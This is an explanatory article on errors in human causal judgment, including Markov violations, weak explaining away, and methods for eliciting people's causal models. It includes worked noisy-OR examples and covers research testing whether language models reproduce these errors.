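# Testing Language Models for Human Errors in Causal Judgment

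## What is a causal judgment, and what makes one wrong?

A causal judgment is an estimate of how likely something is that draws on beliefs about what causes what. Psychologists study these judgments by describing a small causal system in words, reporting the state of some of its parts, and asking how likely another part is to be in a particular state. People get much of this right, but they also make repeatable mistakes. Researchers have recently given the same tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out whether they make the same mistakes. Calling an answer mistaken requires a standard, and the usual one for causal judgments is a mathematical object called a causal Bayes net.

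Suppose that a virus and a bacterium can each cause fever, and that catching one does not affect the chance of catching the other. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient can only estimate the chance that the patient has the virus from how common the virus is. Learning that the patient has a fever should raise the estimate. If a lab test then finds the bacterium, the estimate should fall because the bacterium could explain the fever, but not to zero, because some patients have both. If the test rules out the bacterium, the estimate should rise further, because the bacterium cannot be the cause of the fever. If the lab finds the bacterium before anyone has taken the patient's temperature, the estimate should not change.

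### Causal Bayes nets and the Markov condition

A causal Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by cause-to-effect arrows, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The arrows may not form a loop. The fever example has three variables, the virus (C1), the bacterium (C2) and the fever (E), each either present (1) or absent (0), and its diagram is virus → fever ← bacterium. Its probabilities are the base rate of the virus, the base rate of the bacterium, and the chance of fever under each of the four combinations of the two. The probability of any combination of values for the three variables is P(C1) × P(C2) × P(E | C1, C2), where the bar means "given". A doctor can calculate any other probability involving these variables from these products by adding and dividing.

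Most of the research uses three small causal structures. In a chain, A causes B and B causes C, as when a virus causes fever and the fever causes dehydration. In a common-cause structure, one variable has two effects, as when a virus causes both fever and a cough. In a common-effect structure, also called a collider, two causes share one effect, as in the earlier fever example.

The Markov condition makes these diagrams useful as a standard. Under this condition, once someone knows the state of a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects, direct or indirect. In the chain, a doctor who knows that the patient has a fever learns nothing more about dehydration from hearing about the virus. In the common cause, a doctor who knows that the patient has the virus learns nothing more about the fever from hearing the cough. In both cases, the known variable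 screens off the other two from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) takes the term from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and defines C as screening off B from A when P(A | B and C) = P(A | C).

A common effect works the opposite way. Neither the virus nor the bacterium has a cause in the diagram, so the Markov condition implies that they are independent when the fever is unknown. Once the fever is known, learning whether one is present changes the probability of the other.

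The chain A → B → C and the common cause A ← B → C imply the same independence, that A and C are uninformative about each other once B is known. Observed correlations alone therefore cannot tell the two structures apart, as *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) points out. Doing so also requires something like the order of events in time or an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes.

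The Markov condition can also fail for real variables, even when every arrow in the diagram is right. It can be proved only on the assumption that whatever the diagram leaves out affects each variable independently, so an omitted shared cause is enough to break it. Coarse measurement can break it too. Suppose the virus causes both fever and cough, a heavier infection makes both more likely, and the doctor has recorded only whether the virus is present. Among patients known to have the virus, a cough is then evidence of a heavier infection, and so of fever. A person who treats the cough as evidence of fever in these patients contradicts the diagram but may be right about them. In most of this research, an error in causal judgment is an error relative to the causal story that the person was asked to accept.

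### The noisy-OR and the fever example in numbers

The Markov condition settles which variables are independent. It leaves open how two causes combine to produce their effect, and for that most researchers use the noisy-OR, a rule in which each cause can produce the effect on its own with a certain probability:

P(E=1) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

Here m1 and m2 are the causal strengths, the probabilities that the virus and the bacterium, when present, produce the fever. The leak b is the probability of fever when neither is present, and it covers all causes the story does not mention, such as heatstroke. The formula multiplies probabilities of failure, because the fever stays away only if the unmentioned causes fail to produce it (probability 1 − b) and each cause that is present fails too (1 − m1, 1 − m2). An absent cause has exponent 0, so its factor becomes 1. *Explaining Away,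 Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) notes that with strengths of 1 and no leak, the rule reduces to the ordinary logical "or". In this form the rule covers only generative links, in which a cause makes its effect more likely. Inhibitory links, in which it makes the effect less likely, need a different rule.

Suppose both base rates are .33, both strengths are .67 and the leak is .20. The chance of fever is then .20 with neither cause, 1 − .80 × .33 = .736 with one, and 1 − .80 × .33 × .33 = .913 with both.

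Suppose a patient has a fever and tests positive for the bacterium. Of all patients with the bacterium, .33 also have the virus, and .913 of those run a fever, so .301 have both the virus and a fever. The other .67 don't have the virus, and .736 of them run a fever, so .493 have a fever without the virus. The probability that this patient has the virus is therefore .301 / (.301 + .493), or about .38. For a patient with a fever but no bacterium, the same steps give .33 × .736 = .243 and .67 × .20 = .134, so the probability is .243 / .377, or about .64. If a patient with a fever hasn't been tested for the bacterium, the probability is between these two, at about .51.

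| The bacterium is | Virus, no news of fever | Virus, fever present | Virus, fever absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | .33 | .38 | .14 |
| unknown | .33 | .51 | .14 |
| absent | .33 | .64 | .14 |

The middle column of probabilities shows explaining away, which means lowering belief in one cause of a known effect after learning that another cause was present. The probability that a feverish patient has the virus falls from .51 to .38 once we learn that the patient has the bacterium. It stays above the base rate of .33 because the bacterium does not always cause a fever. If it did, a feverish patient with the bacterium would be no more likely than anyone else to have the virus.

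The last column is less intuitive. Knowing that there is no fever lowers the probability of the virus to .14, and also learning whether the bacterium is present does not change it. Under a noisy-OR, the absence of fever means that each cause, if present, failed separately, and one failure carries no information about the other. Cruz and colleagues consider this case especially revealing for that reason. Someone whose estimate changes with the bacterium is probably assuming that the causes interact or tend to occur together.

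Two differences between judgments summarize how a person or a language model handles a common effect:

EA = P(C1 | E, not C2) − P(C1 | E, C2)

MV = P(C1 | C2) − P(C1 | not C2)

EA measures explaining away, and in the example it is .644 − .379 = .265. A value of zero means the second cause made no difference to the answer, and a negative value means finding one cause raised belief in the other. MV measures a Markov violation, which is a judgment that two variables are dependent when the Markov condition makes them independent. Here the correct value is .33 − .33 = 0. A positive MV means the presence of one cause raised the judged probability of the other. For chains and common causes, the subtraction is the same, with the middle variable or the shared cause held fixed.

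Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) uses the absolute value of MV, which discards the direction of the violation. The signed value keeps the direction, which matters because violations occur both ways. Answers also contain noise, so a tester has to decide how far from zero MV must be to count as a violation. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) counts a violation only when the two judgments differ by more than .05.

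### Tasks with no correct number

The fever example has exact answers because it came with exact probabilities, but many of the tasks psychologists use don't include any. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) prints one of these tasks in full, adapted for language models from an experiment with students. The task describes a society in which high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility, with a sentence on why each might do so. The model is then told that mobility and urbanization are both low, and has to rate from 0 to 100 how likely low interest in religion is.

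The story does not specify the base rates, the strengths or the leak. With a base rate of .50, the noisy-OR answer is 20 if the strength is .75 and 45 if it is .18. A person could give either number without making an identifiable mistake.

Dettki and colleagues deliberately leave the problem incomplete, both to reveal the assumptions that people and language models make and to let ordinary participants attempt it. A problem that states every probability has one right answer, but it mainly tests whether someone can apply the rules of statistics, which few people can do without training.

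The pattern across several answers can be wrong. Some patterns hold for every setting of the net's parameters, and the simplest is MV = 0 in a common effect. It follows from the diagram alone, whatever the base rates, the strengths or the rule for combining causes. The sign of EA is nearly as general. Let p11 be the probability of the effect with both causes present, p10 and p01 the probabilities with only one, and p00 the probability with neither. By Bayes' rule, explaining away occurs when a cause raises the probability of the effect by a smaller factor if the other cause is present, which means that p10 × p01 exceeds p11 × p00. Under a noisy-OR, the difference is exactly (1 − b) × m1 × m2, which is positive whenever both causes have some strength and the leak is below 1. EA must therefore be positive, provided that neither base rate is 0 or 1.

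The size of explaining away depends on the leak. If the base rates and strengths in the fever example stay the same, EA is .60 with no leak and .09 with a leak of .50. Weak explaining away is therefore not an error in itself. It may come from a reasonable belief that many other things cause fever, and Dettki acknowledges that the prompts in that study do not specify whether unmentioned causes count. But a person with that belief should also put the chance of fever at about .50 when both the virus and the bacterium are absent. If the same person puts it at .10, the answers are inconsistent. This is why researchers look for a single setting of the net that comes close to all of a person's answers at once.

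The prediction about EA also assumes that either cause can produce the effect alone. When an effect needs both, the sign can reverse. Suppose that fever has a probability of .90 with both infections and .10 otherwise, with base rates of .33 as before. In a feverish patient, the probability of the virus is then .33 if the bacterium is ruled out and .82 if it is found, so EA is about −.49. A task has to make clear whether the effect needs one cause or both before a missing or negative EA can count as a mistake.

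### Implicit beliefs and stated diagrams

Even if no single answer reveals an error, a researcher can use a set of answers to infer an implicit causal belief, which the person may never have put into words. Someone who lowers their estimate for the virus after hearing about the bacterium, but only when there is a fever, is reasoning as if fever were a common effect of the two. A researcher can also ask the person to draw the causal diagram or describe it in sentences, but the belief they state may differ from the implicit one.

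Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang (2025) in which people interacted with a system of three binary variables for 100 rounds. Afterwards, participants gave a full list of probability judgments, including what would happen if someone set each variable from outside, and drew the causal relations as they saw them. The probability judgments predicted participants' later choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the judgments.

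One possible reason is how people read arrows. Formally, an arrow only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules one out. It is unclear whether people who draw these diagrams understand this, or whether someone who draws two arrows meeting at fever intends the diagram to imply explaining away. A drawing or verbal account is evidence of what a person will say about causes, but the evidence so far suggests that it is a poor substitute for the person's actual judgments. The same caution seems sensible for language models, which can produce a fluent causal explanation on request.

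### Language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, to predict what comes next. It generates an answer piece by piece, each time choosing among likely continuations. In direct prompting, the user's text, called the prompt, asks for a number at once. In chain-of-thought prompting, it asks for written reasoning first and then the number. The temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At 0 the model takes the most likely continuation, so it gives nearly the same answer each time a question is repeated. Dettki and colleagues tried five temperatures between 0 and 1 but for this reason reported only the results at 0. That option is disappearing. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rejects any temperature other than the default, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5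 model*. Testers of such models have to ask each question many times and look at the spread of the answers.

Language models learn from human writing, so it is plausible that they pick up human errors too. Research on other kinds of bias provides some evidence for this. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied more than 30 cognitive biases across the two main stages of training, pretraining (on general text) and finetuning (on examples of instructions and good responses). When they swapped the finetuning data between models, models with the same pretraining still had more similar biases than models that shared only the finetuning data.

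Finetuning can also add a bias that the pretraining text did not supply, or replace one that it did. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares a model's preferences before and after finetuning. When asked to name a random butterfly, for example, both versions prefer to answer "Monarch". Preferences that survived a rewording of the request were more often present before finetuning, while less stable preferences more often reflected changes made during finetuning. So far, models seem to inherit human errors in causal judgment only weakly. Most of the more than 20 models that Dettki and colleagues tested on common-effect tasks did not reproduce the typical human errors.

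## How do psychologists find out what causal model a person holds?

A person's causal model can differ from the experimenter's in which variables are causally linked, the direction and strength of each link, and how several causes combine. No single question reveals all of this, so psychologists use several methods, and the same person can seem to hold different models depending on the method.

### Diagrams, pairs and descriptions

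The most direct method is to ask the person to draw the model as a diagram. For example, a researcher shows the labels "virus", "fever" and "dehydration" and asks the person to draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly causes. The researcher treats each arrow as a belief in a direct link, and each missing arrow as a belief that there is none. Drawing is fast and covers the whole system, but it doesn't show how strong each link is or how causes combine. It also doesn't record doubt, because someone who thinks an arrow is probably right must either draw it or leave it out.

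Alternatively, the researcher can go through the variables in pairs, asking "Does the virus directly cause dehydration?" In a survey printed in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026), respondents enter 1 if they think smoking directly influences lung cancer and 0 if they don't. This method keeps people from forgetting a pair, but Ambuehl and colleagues point out that the questions may alert them to links they would otherwise have ignored. Someone who overlooks the word "directly" will also answer yes when the virus causes dehydration only through fever. The researcher will then add an arrow from the virus straight to dehydration, and the diagram will no longer imply that fever screens off the virus from dehydration.

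People can also describe causes in their own words, as they normally do, but these descriptions are hard to turn into diagrams. Ambuehl and colleagues report a study by Andre and others (2024), who asked people what had caused a rise in inflation and had two assistants convert each answer into arrows. When one assistant saw a link between two factors, the other saw it 77% of the time. They produced identical diagrams for only 51% of the answers, and when one assistant's diagram included an indirect effect, the other's matched it 21% of the time. Such details distinguish chains and common causes from simple lists of causes.

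### Drawing compared with questions about removal

*A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure* (Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues, 2025) compared drawing with a pairwise method that avoids the word "cause". One group drew arrows in Loopy, an online drawing tool. The other answered questions about what would happen if a part were missing, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still generate light without the outlet. The researchers counted a "no" as a causal relation from the outlet to the bulb. Such answers also include indirect causes, since the outlet affects the bulb through the cord. The researchers therefore generally deleted the direct arrow between two parts when the answers also gave an indirect path.

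Both groups saw a labelled picture of each object and a table of what its parts do. After exclusions, the first experiment had 195 participants, recruited online. It used four light sources with four to six parts each. The second had 233 participants and used ten objects, ranging from a hand mixer with five parts to a bicycle with twelve. Each person worked on three of them.

The researchers scored every diagram against a reference diagram that they had agreed on among themselves and checked against expert knowledge. The hit rate is the share of real links that a participant reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent links that the participant reported. A third measure, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. d′ is zero for someone who cannot tell real links from absent ones.

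| | Light sources, drawing | Light sources, removal questions | Ten objects, drawing | Ten objects, removal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .54 | .75 | .29 | .54 |
| False-alarm rate | .12 | .18 | .09 | .23 |
| d′ | 1.46 | 2.14 | .67 | .92 |
| Average number of links | 4.69 | 6.96 | 8.40 | 21.82 |

The removal questions produced more correct links than drawing did, but also more incorrect ones, and on average they separated real from absent links better. Ranked by d′, people's understanding of the objects followed the same order with both methods, with the flashlight first, then the desk lamp, the wall lamp and the kerosene lamp. With the ten more varied objects, the removal questions had a smaller advantage in d′, and it was statistically significant for only three objects. For the sink, drawing had the higher average, though that difference could be due to chance.

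Tatlidil and colleagues suspect that the removal questions did better because they make people consider every pair. The experiments cannot confirm this, because the two methods also differed in how narrowly they defined a cause. Asking about every pair takes N² questions for an object with N parts, or 144 for the bicycle. Kim (2025), in *Structural vs. Functional Causal Models for Robotic Planning*, built an interface that reduces this burden by having people group the parts, then answer questions about whole groups, and then about parts within a group. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a method in which an expert answers a limited series of questions chosen for what they are likely to reveal.

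The wording of the question also affects the answers. The chimney of the kerosene lamp is there to prevent smoke. The researchers count the fire as a cause of the chimney's function, because without fire there is no smoke to prevent. A participant who thinks that the chimney could still do its job without fire answers "yes" and loses a hit, despite understanding the lamp. Kim varied the question, asking whether a part would keep its structural integrity, perform its function or produce its effect, and obtained statistically different diagrams.

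The deletion rule may also remove links that people believe exist. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, 136 people drew the causal structure of a story in which one agent's action led to another's, which led to the outcome. About a quarter of them, 32 people, drew the chain and added a direct arrow from the first agent to the outcome. Tatlidil and colleagues could justify the rule because no part in their objects acted both directly and indirectly on another, but a tester can't assume that people's causal models never include both kinds of link.

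A larger reservation is that the score measures how well people's answers match how a lamp really works, so a method can raise it by helping them think. Tatlidil and colleagues conclude that people may not store a fixed causal model, and may instead construct one in response to the method. If so, the highest-scoring method may be a poor choice for studying errors, because it could remove some of them.

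### Ratings of causal strength

Researchers measure the strength of a causal link by asking for a rating. In one version of the survey in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, respondents rate how strongly they believe that smoking is "an upstream causal variable" of lung cancer. The survey's designers interpret a higher score as a stronger influence, including any influence through intermediate variables. But respondents could equally take the question to be about how confident they are that the link exists. Someone who is certain that smoking causes cancer, but only in a small share of smokers, could reasonably give a high score to express confidence or a low one to express weak influence.

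Even a question that is clearly about strength can have several right answers. In the fever example from the previous section, the virus produces a fever on its own with probability .67. About .79 of all patients with the virus have a fever, because the bacterium and unmentioned causes also contribute. The figure is .38 among patients without the virus, so the virus raises the chance of fever by about .42. A person with perfect knowledge could therefore answer 67, 79 or 42 when asked how strongly the virus causes fever on a scale from 0 to 100. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers who use ratings need to ask a precise question, such as "Of 100 people who have the virus and no other possible cause of fever, how many will get a fever from it?" Ratings also don't show whether the person thinks two causes act separately or only together.

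### Conditional probability judgments

Psychologists get most of their evidence on errors in causal judgment by telling people the values of some variables and asking for the probability of another. In *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, Rehder (2025) taught 112 students about systems of four variables in economics, meteorology or sociology. A student might read that an economy had low interest rates and a normal trade deficit, then move a marker on a scale from 0% to 100% to show how likely it was to have high retirement savings. Each student answered 32 such questions.

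A single answer reveals little about a person's causal model, so researchers compare answers to questions that differ in only one variable, as in the calculation of MV. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, participants also judged the case in which that variable is unknown, so a violation appears as a trend across three answers.

The method doesn't require the person to know anything about arrows or independence, but it can't distinguish a chain from a common cause, so it can't determine the direction of some arrows. The number of questions also grows quickly, from 27 for three binary variables to 108 for four. With three variables, each can be the target while each of the other two is present, absent or unknown.

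People also answer equivalent questions inconsistently. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* by asking six types of question about a common cause, each in four versions in each of five subject areas. Without these repeats, a researcher can mistake a person's inconsistency for a belief. The correct answers were known. For example, the probability of an effect given its cause was .80 whatever the state of the other effect, and the probability of the cause was .94 when both effects were present and .50 when only one was.

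Some experiments ask for a choice instead of a number. In Rehder's *Human Deviations from Normative Causal Reasoning* (2006), participants learned that high interest rates cause both small trade deficits and low retirement savings. They then read about two economies with high interest rates, one of which was also known to have a small trade deficit. They said which economy was more likely to have low savings, or that the two were equally likely, which is the correct answer. When Rehder removed the "equally likely" option in a later experiment, participants made many more errors. Someone who sees no difference but has to choose will probably pick the economy with the extra fact, so a forced choice can turn a very slight leaning into an apparent error. Participants who had to justify their choices aloud made more errors than those who had to answer within 14 seconds.

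### Interventions and counterfactuals

Psychologists can ask about interventions to learn which way a person thinks a causal arrow points when probability judgments don't reveal it. In the fever example, a resident of the town who has no fever has a .14 probability of having the virus. If everyone in the town has taken a drug that prevents fever, the absence of fever is no longer evidence about the virus, so the probability returns to the base rate of .33. A person who gives a lower probability without the drug than with it is treating the virus as a cause of fever, and understands that preventing an effect does not change its cause.

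The same kind of question distinguishes a chain, A → B → C, from a common-cause structure, A ← B → C. Setting A from outside changes B in the chain but not in the common-cause structure. Ambuehl and colleagues review experiments in which people broadly recognize this difference.

A counterfactual question is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different: "This patient has the virus, no bacterium and a fever. Would the patient have had a fever without the virus?" The answer has to use what we know about this patient. In the noisy-OR example, unmentioned causes produce a fever in .20 of all people, and .736 of patients with only the virus have one. Given that this patient has a fever, the chance that unmentioned causes would have caused it without the virus is .20 / .736, or about .27. A person who answers .20 has given the general rate for people with neither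 infection and ignored the fact that this patient has a fever.

These questions depend on the person imagining the change the researcher intends. "Without the virus" could mean that the patient never caught it, or that a doctor cured it with a drug that has its own effects. The removal questions about lamps are also limited because a yes or no answer doesn't show how strong the person thinks a causal link is.

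### Learning from cases and choosing tests

In a learning task, people work out the causal story from data, whereas in the methods so far they already know it or read it in the instructions. A participant sees patient records one at a time, each showing whether the virus, bacterium and fever were present, and then answers "Which of these four diagrams produced the records?" or one of the questions above. The answer shows what the person concluded from the evidence, though a wrong answer may come from forgetting the records, misjudging how often things occurred together, or reasoning badly from a correct diagram.

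People who receive the same training can still reach different conclusions. In *Inhibitory Learning with Bidirectional Outcomes*, 71 people in one group chose among four causal structures after a learning task, and their choices split 23, 20, 19 and 9. An average over such a group may not describe anyone in it. Making people choose only one structure also hides their uncertainty, so researchers sometimes let them divide their belief among several candidate diagrams, as in the experiments described in *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?* (2021).

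The pace at which people see cases may also matter. Laboratory participants usually see them back to back. *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks* used a smartphone application built to show one case a day for 24 days, which is closer to how people learn whether a medicine works for them.

In some tasks people also choose which evidence to see, and their choices are informative. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen (2024) in which participants could look at 18 charts before deciding between two causal models. They rarely opened the charts needed to judge how strongly variables moved together, which suggests they were checking only whether a correlation existed. The drawback is that people who choose their own tests end up with different data. *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* acknowledges this problem in a comparison of people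 with causal discovery algorithms. The people and the algorithms had the same records, but the records came from forces that the human participants had chosen to apply.

### Controls that make the answers interpretable

All these methods can pick up beliefs that people did not get from the story. If students already think that thrifty countries have small trade deficits, they will treat savings and deficits as related whatever diagram they have learned. Researchers therefore prefer unfamiliar material, such as the invented alien diseases that some participants learned about in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (2013). The title of Goedert, Ellefson and Rehder's *Differences in the Weighting and Choice of Evidence for Plausible versus Implausible Causes* indicates that plausibility also affects how people treat data.

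Unfamiliar material rarely removes prior beliefs completely, so experimenters also vary whether the high or low value of a variable acts as the cause or the effect. In Rehder's 2006 experiments, some participants learned that high interest rates cause low retirement savings, and others learned that they cause high retirement savings. A prior belief that raises the first group's answers should lower the second group's, so averaging across the groups cancels its effect and shows the influence of the causal structure. An individual who saw only one version may still have answered from prior belief.

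Experimenters usually also state a mechanism for each link. Participants in Rehder's 2025 experiment learned that low interest rates reduce trade deficits because cheap loans let businesses invest in modern manufacturing and export the resulting low-cost products. Stating a mechanism makes the link believable and discourages people from inventing their own. Each link needs a separate mechanism, because if two effects share one, people have a reason to treat them as connected even when their cause is known.

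If a participant misreads the story, their wrong answer is not evidence about how they reason about causes. Psychologists can catch misreadings by asking comprehension questions before the main task, and can keep the story in view so that participants don't have to remember it. The alien-disease study did both, and Rehder kept the causal relations on the lower half of the screen throughout.

Finally, experimenters randomise the order of the questions. Otherwise, tiredness or practice would affect the same questions for everyone, and early answers would influence later ones in the same way. Someone who gets the same question twice in a row with one fact changed may also notice the comparison and conclude that the fact ought to matter.

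### When a drawing and a set of judgments disagree

A person can draw virus → fever ← bacterium and still judge the virus more likely when the bacterium is present. One reason, mentioned in the previous section, may be that people do not read missing arrows as ruling anything out. Another may be that the person is unsure which diagram is right, in which case their judgments can contradict their drawing even though they are reasoning consistently. Suppose someone gives a probability of .70 to this diagram and .30 to one in which the virus also makes the bacterial infection more likely. They draw the first when asked for a single diagram, but may average over both when asked for probabilities. If under the second diagram the chance of the virus is .60 with the bacterium and about .20 without it, the averages are .41 and .29, so MV is .12.

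Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered a study that tests for this kind of consistency. They plan to compare each participant's beliefs about the effects of interventions with those implied by a single diagram fitted to the data that the participant saw. For instance, a person who believes in a chain should expect the first variable to stop affecting the last once the middle one is fixed. They will then repeat the comparison with weighted mixtures of diagrams. Ambuehl and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, people's beliefs were about three times closer to the best mixture than random answers would be, though much of the variation remained unexplained. Different mixtures can imply the same beliefs, so a good fit does not show which diagrams a person has in mind.

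The conflict may also come from reasoning. Someone can understand a diagram but fail to work out what it implies, or reason well about fevers but not know how to draw what they know. A correct drawing followed by a Markov violation is evidence that the person understood the story and then departed from it. A drawing with an extra arrow suggests that they changed the story, in which case their judgment may be correct for the structure they drew. But the drawing can't settle this alone. In the study of agents in a causal chain, the structure people drew had no detectable relation to how much they blamed each agent for causing the outcome. A drawing shows which structure a person will endorse when asked for one, but their judgments also contain noise and errors of calculation, on top of whatever structure they use to answer.

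### Using the methods with language models

Most of these questions are already text, so they need little change for a text-only language model. *Evaluating bivariate causal statements* notes that people find pairs of variables easier than whole diagrams and that language models show a similar pattern, so the choice between pairs and diagrams probably matters for models too.

| Method | What it recovers | What it misses | Use with a text-only model |
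|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a diagram | Arrows the person will endorse | Strengths, doubt, forgotten links | Adapt: the model lists arrows in words |
| Judging pairs | Presence and direction of each link | Strengths; may confuse direct and indirect links | Unchanged |
| Free description | Which causes come to mind | Often the exact structure | Unchanged |
| Rating strength | Perceived influence of a cause | How causes combine; wording may be ambiguous | Unchanged |
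| Conditional probabilities | Independence, explaining away, fitted strengths | Direction of some arrows | Nearly unchanged: a typed number replaces the scale |
| Interventions and counterfactuals | Direction, and what depends on what | Strengths, if answers are yes or no | Unchanged if the text states the change exactly |
| Learning from cases | Conclusions drawn from data | Whether an error lies in memory, learning or reasoning | Adapt: written records stay in view, which removes most of the memory load |
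| Choosing tests | Which possibilities the person is checking | Comparability, since each person sees different data | Adapt: a program must return the result of each test |

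## Which mistakes do people make about independence?

People make two main mistakes about independence. They let a variable influence their judgment even when a known cause or middle link makes it uninformative. They also explain away too little, meaning that when an effect has occurred and they learn that one of its two possible causes was present, they don't lower their estimate of the other enough. Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann (2017) measured both mistakes in *Failures of explaining away and screening off in described versus experienced causal learning scenarios*. Researchers later used their results as the human baseline for language models.

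### Rehder and Waldmann's experiments

Rehder and Waldmann ran two experiments with 144 students each, using causal stories from economics, meteorology and sociology. The first experiment was on a common effect, as when low interest rates and high trade deficits each cause low retirement savings. The second was on a common cause, as when low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Each variable could instead have a normal value, which counted as the absence of the stated one.

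One group of students read a description of the causal relations. A second group instead received a data sheet of sample cases, in which the variables went together as the causal structure implies. The sheet didn't mention causes. A third group received both the description and the data sheet. All the students then judged probabilities by moving a slider from 0 to 100. In a typical common-effect item, they read about an economy with low retirement savings and a high trade deficit, and judged how likely it was that interest rates were low.

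Subtracting that answer from the answer for an economy with low retirement savings and a normal trade deficit gives EA. The same subtraction, with items that don't mention retirement savings, gives MV for the two causes. In the common-cause experiment, MV is how much a small trade deficit, compared with a normal one, raises the judged probability of high retirement savings when interest rates are low.

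The students did explain away, but by much less than they should have. The correct EA was .46, but the averages were about .15 and .25 in two of the conditions in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures* (Derringer and Rottman, 2018). The students also treated the two causes as related when they knew nothing about the effect, and they failed to screen off in the common cause. MV should be zero in both cases. Among students who had learned the causal relations in *Beyond Markov* (Rehder, 2016), it was about .18 for the common cause and about half that for the two independent causes. Derringer and Rottman found values of .15 and .06 for the common cause in two conditions.

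### How a causal description made judgments worse

The students who saw only the data judged most accurately, with the smallest Markov violations and the strongest explaining away. Students who received the same data and a causal description did worse. This is surprising because the data sheet already contained what they needed, and the description was true and should, if anything, have told them which correlations to ignore.

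Rehder and Waldmann attribute the errors to a rich-get-richer bias, in which people judge a variable more likely to be present when more of the other variables in the causal story are present. They think this bias operates alongside correct reasoning about the causal structure. A student who reads that low interest rates cause small trade deficits and high savings may start to think that the three go together, and so expect an economy with two of them to have the third. Someone who sees only rows of data has less reason to think this way. Another possible explanation is that students who read a description paid less attention to the data.

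Language models are usually given the causal story without any data, so the human group with the most similar task is one that made relatively large errors.

People can make the same errors without a causal description. Derringer and Rottman recruited 230 people online and showed them fictional microbes one at a time, 55 to 58 in each data set. Participants predicted features such as the shape of the nucleus or the length of the cilia, without being told how the features were related. In one data set, knowing one feature made the other two almost uninformative about each other. When both known features pointed to an oval nucleus, for example, participants gave it an average probability of .75, and the correct answer was .83. When the feature that should have barely mattered pointed the other way, they gave it .52, although the correct answer was .80.

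These participants had learned which pairs of features went together, then relied on one of those correlations when it no longer held. They also had to remember the microbes, whereas a data sheet shows all the cases at once. This may be why they did worse than Rehder and Waldmann's data-only group, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

### Do the errors survive experience and payment?

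A description of causal links doesn't specify how strong they are, and people may not realize that it rules out the links it doesn't mention. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) therefore gave 51 undergraduates both a causal diagram and 32 cases. Each case showed whether a healthy person had a high or low level of each of three substances in the body. Participants then estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high level of one substance, and earned 8 cents for each correct answer.

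They could have found the correct answers by counting. For the chain and the common cause, 12 of the 32 people had high levels of the middle substance and the first outer substance, and 9 of those 12 also had a high level of the second outer substance. Another 4 people had a high level of the middle substance but a low level of the first outer one, and 3 of those 4 had a high level of the second. Both ratios are .75, so when the middle substance is high, knowing the level of the first outer substance doesn't help predict the level of the second.

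For the common effect, 10 people had the effect and one particular cause, and 6 of them also had the other cause. Another 4 people had the effect without the first cause, and all of them had the other cause, because nothing else in these data could produce the effect. The correct EA is therefore 1.00 − .60 = .40.

| What the participant knew | Correct probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: middle link present, other end present | .75 | .78 |
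| Chain: middle link present, other end absent | .75 | .59 |
| Common cause: cause present, other effect present | .75 | .77 |
| Common cause: cause present, other effect absent | .75 | .65 |
| Common effect: effect present, other cause present | .60 | .70 |
| Common effect: effect present, other cause unknown | .71 | .59 |
| Common effect: effect present, other cause absent | 1.00 | .69 |

The averages for the chain and the common cause also include mirror-image questions, in which the middle substance was low. The Markov violations were statistically significant for both structures, with 95% confidence intervals of .13 to .22 for the chain and .07 to .16 for the common cause.

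The answers were almost right when the screened-off variable was present. The error came mainly from answers that were too low when it was absent, as in the microbe experiment. In the second experiment of *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, answers also differed more between the absent and unknown cases (12.6 points) than between the unknown and present cases (5.4 points). A test that compares only "present" with "unknown" would therefore miss much of the violation.

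Rottman and Hastie also ran a study with 50 undergraduates in which each variable was a number from 0 to 100. Coarse labels such as "high" and "low" can give people a good reason to use the screened-off variable, and exact amounts largely remove that reason. Participants still gave weight to the screened-off variable in the common cause. The effect in the chain was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Coarse labels may therefore explain some Markov violations, but probably not all.

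### How general is the failure to screen off?

People also make this mistake when they choose between two cases instead of giving a number. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, reports five experiments in which adults showed a "small but tenacious" tendency to violate the Markov condition. They often assumed that the presence of one variable implied the presence of others causally related to it, even when the causal structure made them independent.

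Careful thought doesn't seem to remove the error. Response deadlines had no effect on it in Rehder's 2014 experiments. In Rehder's 2006 experiments, errors rose slightly when participants had to explain their choices, even though they could still answer "equally likely". The time-pressure experiments gave people 6, 9 or 20 seconds to respond, and shorter deadlines made answers less accurate overall but didn't change the size of the Markov violations. The error wasn't mainly due to guessing either, since violations were not larger when confidence was low.

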